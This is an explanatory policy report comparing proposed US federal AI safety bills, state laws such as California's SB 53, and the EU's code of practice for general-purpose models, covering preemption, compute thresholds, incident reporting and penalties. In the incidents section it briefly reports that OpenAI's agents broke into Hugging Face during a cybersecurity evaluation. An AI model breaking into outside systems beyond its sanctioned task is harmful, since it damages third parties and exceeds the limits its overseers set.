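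The July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the laws the bill would displace. Its preemption was narrower than the June draft's but had no end date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would restrict states permanently. Another commentator, whose reaction Capitol Releases collected, called the bill a step in the right direction but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, because otherwise there could be a period with neither.

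In September, Senate negotiators were still trying to override state AI laws. Their draft would also have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

After the November midterm elections, the main House proposals moved toward allowing stronger state laws. On 19 November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that would let such laws stand. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Targeted News Service reports that the three published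 draft text on 2 December.

| Proposal | Status | Who checks developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Licensed private verifiers, twice a year | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | Bars new duties on catastrophic risk, with no end date |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Published November 2026 | Independent verifiers | Stronger state laws stand |
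| SAFE AI Act | Outline November 2026, draft text December | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger state laws stand |

The SAFE AI Act keeps SB 53's safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency, but they are no longer its main provisions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and that models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of development, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. SB 53 has none of these measures. Hashim's main worry is that most of them would start only after 18 months.

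A Senate bill from Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, would go further in a different way, by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It too would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." But the shift has come with less Republican support. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not sponsoring the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking. As of 4 December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three new bills with a Republican backer.

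Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be able to vote on such bills from January 2027, when he takes the House seat San Francisco voters elected him to in November. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the variety of state laws.

### One national rule, or a minimum?

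The argument for a ceiling starts from the fact that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If Illinois demands an audit, the company's customers in Texas help pay for it, although they had no vote on it. The FRONTIER Act's title page describes it as oversight of AI "in interstate and foreign commerce," which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsors said it would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations." A national agency can also know things that an emergency office in Sacramento probably can't, especially about weapons and foreign hackers.

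The state laws differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions, and a company can meet all three incident deadlines by meeting the shortest. SB 53's success as a template therefore weakens the case for displacing it. But supporters of a ceiling can answer that the laws may not stay similar. New York's new office can write its own rules, Illinois will have its own audits, and if a dozen states each required a separate audit, companies would face real costs.

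Different state deadlines for the same report are a nuisance for developers, but conflicting rules about how to build a model, or whether a company may release it, would be far worse because a developer can't easily make a different model for each state. The case for a single national rule is therefore strongest for the powers that the new federal bills would create, such as blocking a release, and weakest for the disclosure duties that states have enacted so far.

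Those who want federal law to set only a floor point out that New York shortened the deadline and Illinois added audits within ten months of SB 53's signing. If Congress had made California's version national law in October 2025 and barred states from changing it, both changes would have required another act of Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories of democracy, whose different approaches could inform a federal law.

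King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives a reason to think that a federal law need not stop the rules from developing. He praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical standards out of the statute and having licensed verifiers judge each framework, so that expectations can rise as practice improves. That would help companies better manage the risks the law already covers. But the definition in SB 53 leaves out a good deal, and King's approach would not help a state that noticed a kind of harm missing from the federal definition.

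A floor also gives companies less reason to support a federal bill, because it offers them no relief from state rules. They may accept tougher federal rules in return for that relief. Someone who cares mostly about catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer a strong federal law with a ceiling to three state disclosure laws and no federal law. The June draft was a poor version of that bargain because it contained no binding safety standards comparable to those in the SAFE AI Act. The bargain would be safer for the states if the ceiling had an expiry date, or if state laws lapsed only once federal ones were working.

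Engine, an advocacy group for startups, objects to the shared template. The revenue threshold spares startups the heaviest duties, but the computing threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations, and more small companies will be able to reach it as computing gets cheaper. Every legislature that copies the computing threshold will have to update it.

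## How does SB 53 compare with the EU's code of practice, and did either shape the other?

The EU's code of practice covers more models and more kinds of harm than SB 53, and the law behind it carries far larger fines, but SB 53 makes companies tell the public more. There is little evidence that either text was copied from the other. Their timetables overlapped almost exactly, and both sets of drafters could draw on safety policies that AI companies had been publishing since 2023.

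### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to CSIS, providers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk," and their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

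The act says little about how to do any of this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission, two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to convince the Commission in some other way that it complies with the act.

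Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the AI Act, but it welcomed SB 53 two months later.

### The two texts compared

| Matter | EU safety and security chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or designated individually | Above 10^26 operations |
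| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and others such as threats to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control |
| Risk assessment | Required for each model, with a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | As the developer's own framework provides |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but large developers must disclose its extent |
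| What the regulator gets | Full framework, and a report on each model before release | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| What the public gets | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risks | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation |

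Both lists of risks cover the worst cases, but the EU sets no minimum number of casualties. If a model helped someone make a poison that killed one person, the company would probably have to report it to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company would not have to report it in California, because a single death of that kind falls far below the law's threshold.

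The code also requires signatories to act on their risk assessments. Under one measure, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), they must base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which narrows this difference. But the AI Office sees those criteria and can challenge them, whereas no California agency is responsible for judging whether a framework is good enough.

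Outside evaluation was contentious in both places. Although the AI Act doesn't require it, the code does, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. According to CSIS, companies objected that this went beyond the act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework." California's legislators dropped their audit requirement, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the result for holding companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to check them. California may yet require more outside evaluation than the EU. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office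 published recommendations for mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

SB 53 is stricter than the EU code about publication. Signatories to the code must send their most detailed document, the model report, to the AI Office before they put a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have to publish only summaries of that report and of their framework, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A California developer must publish the framework itself on its website and justify any redactions. SB 53 is therefore more useful to outside researchers checking whether a company kept its promises, but the code is more useful to regulators assessing whether a model is safe.

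### Incidents and penalties

The EU code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. All but the first of these deadlines are longer than New York's 72 hours, and CSIS says that the EU gives companies more time than most American bills do. But none is longer than California's ordinary 15-day limit.

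The range of reportable events matters more than the number of days. The code requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if somebody is hurt. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack, which Wiener called a mistake. The code lists cyberattacks as reportable breaches, but a company might argue that the AI Act exempts testing of models before release, so the code's broader wording does not guarantee a report either.

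The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company with €200 million could face €15 million in the EU but no civil penalties under SB 53, because its revenue is too low. The EU fines are for breaking the act, and breaking a promise in the code is evidence of that rather than a separate offense.

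### A model that only one law covers

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in both Paris and Los Angeles. That is five times the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties for systemic risk, unless it can show that the model is an exception. But it is only half of California's threshold, so if this is the largest model the company has ever trained or begun to train, the company is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53.

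Suppose the company has also trained a second model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company is then a large frontier developer and must have a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. Transparency reports are required for individual models, according to the National Law Review, so the company must publish one only for the larger model. The smaller model also couldn't cause a "critical safety incident," because that definition is limited to frontier models. Only the whistleblower protections would apply to the smaller model.

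Both laws count computing power used beyond the first training run. SB 53 includes the developer's later modifications, such as reinforcement learning. The AI Act's preamble also includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. A developer that spent 0.9 × 10^26 operations on training and 0.2 × 10^26 on producing the data could argue that it was still below California's threshold. When one company modifies another's model, the Commission's guidelines treat the modifying company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. For the model in the example, that would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

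These counting rules matter more now than when legislators chose the thresholds. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the first stage, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of all training computation when the EU drafted its act. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

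Some of the world's best models fall between the two thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 therefore does not require a transparency report for most of the 2026 Claude models, though the AI Act would cover any that used more than 10^25 operations.

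This doesn't free Anthropic from SB 53, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Another LessWrong commenter guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed it. Anthropic also publishes system cards for its models whether or not the law requires them. But a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could lawfully publish nothing, which is close to what Newsom warned about when he vetoed SB 1047.

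A lower threshold has drawbacks too. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Some of those fifteen were probably well behind the best, yet their developers would have to do a lot of paperwork. The EU can correct errors in both directions, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, whereas California needs new legislation. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions yearly from 2027 and must consider thresholds used in international standards, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, so European practice has a formal way to influence SB 53 in future.

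### Did California borrow from Europe, or Europe from California?

SB 53 came after the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, but that doesn't show that SB 53's drafters used the act or the code. Some observers assumed that California had followed Europe. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine compared SB 53 to California's consumer privacy law, which came after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and wrote that the state had "once again followed suit."

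Wiener announced the bill's transparency duties on 9 July 2025, one day before the Commission published the final code, so neither could have been modelled on the other's final text. California's lawmakers could have read the code's public drafts, which had been appearing since November 2024, or the final version before they amended the bill in September. The Commission's experts could have read SB 1047. The dates permit some borrowing in both directions, but not the wholesale copying that happened in New York.

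The wording gives little reason to suspect further influence. The two texts define their risks differently and set different thresholds, and SB 53 uses neither the term "systemic risk" nor the code's tiers of incidents. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is the detail most likely to have come from Europe, but one round number is weak evidence. SB 1047 had proposed 72 hours, and the AI Act already used 15 days as the general limit for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems.

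The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee attributed its amendments to the Working Group Report rather than the EU code, calling them "additional recommendations" from the report. They included a duty to disclose capability thresholds. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU code as complying with California's rules, but the legislature didn't agree to that. The final act lets developers substitute federal incident-reporting standards, but not European ones.

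The companies' own policies explain the resemblance better. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organization that evaluates AI models, dates the first of them to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before drafting of the code began and while SB 1047 was still before the legislature. METR counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. CSIS cites a comparison by Oxford researchers that found much agreement between these policies and the code. SB 53's wording also suggests the companies' influence. In September 2025, lawmakers renamed the bill's "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks", and Meta already had a policy called the Frontier AI Framework.

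Existing practice can't explain everything, since companies had not volunteered to give a regulator a report before every release or to pay fines, and legislators still had to decide which promises to make compulsory. Some of the same people also advised in both California and the EU. Rishi Bommasani was a lead author of California's working group report and a vice-chair of the code's transparency group, and Bengio had publicly supported SB 1047 before he helped to write the code. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter, later co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide credits the law with inspiring New York and Illinois.

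The most plausible account is what CSIS calls "coevolution," in which companies, researchers and campaigners brought the same ideas to both the law and the code. This account is hard to disprove, because shared advisers could have passed on a particular clause without leaving a trace in the documents. The evidence rules out the claim that SB 53 inspired the code, since the Commission published the code eleven weeks before Newsom signed the law.

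### One framework for both?

A company could write a single framework for both regimes. The framework would have to cover every model above 10^25 operations and include the EU's extra risks. The company would then have to send the full text to the AI Office and publish a version that met California's rules on redaction. SB 53 makes this easier by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards. In *Compliance in a Global AI Market*, the law firm Freshfields pointed companies to the overlap between the two regimes.

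METR's survey covers twelve company policies and refers to both the code and SB 53, which suggests that much of the policies' content serves for both. But companies don't always keep their commitments in one document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its framework, so it may prefer to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document.
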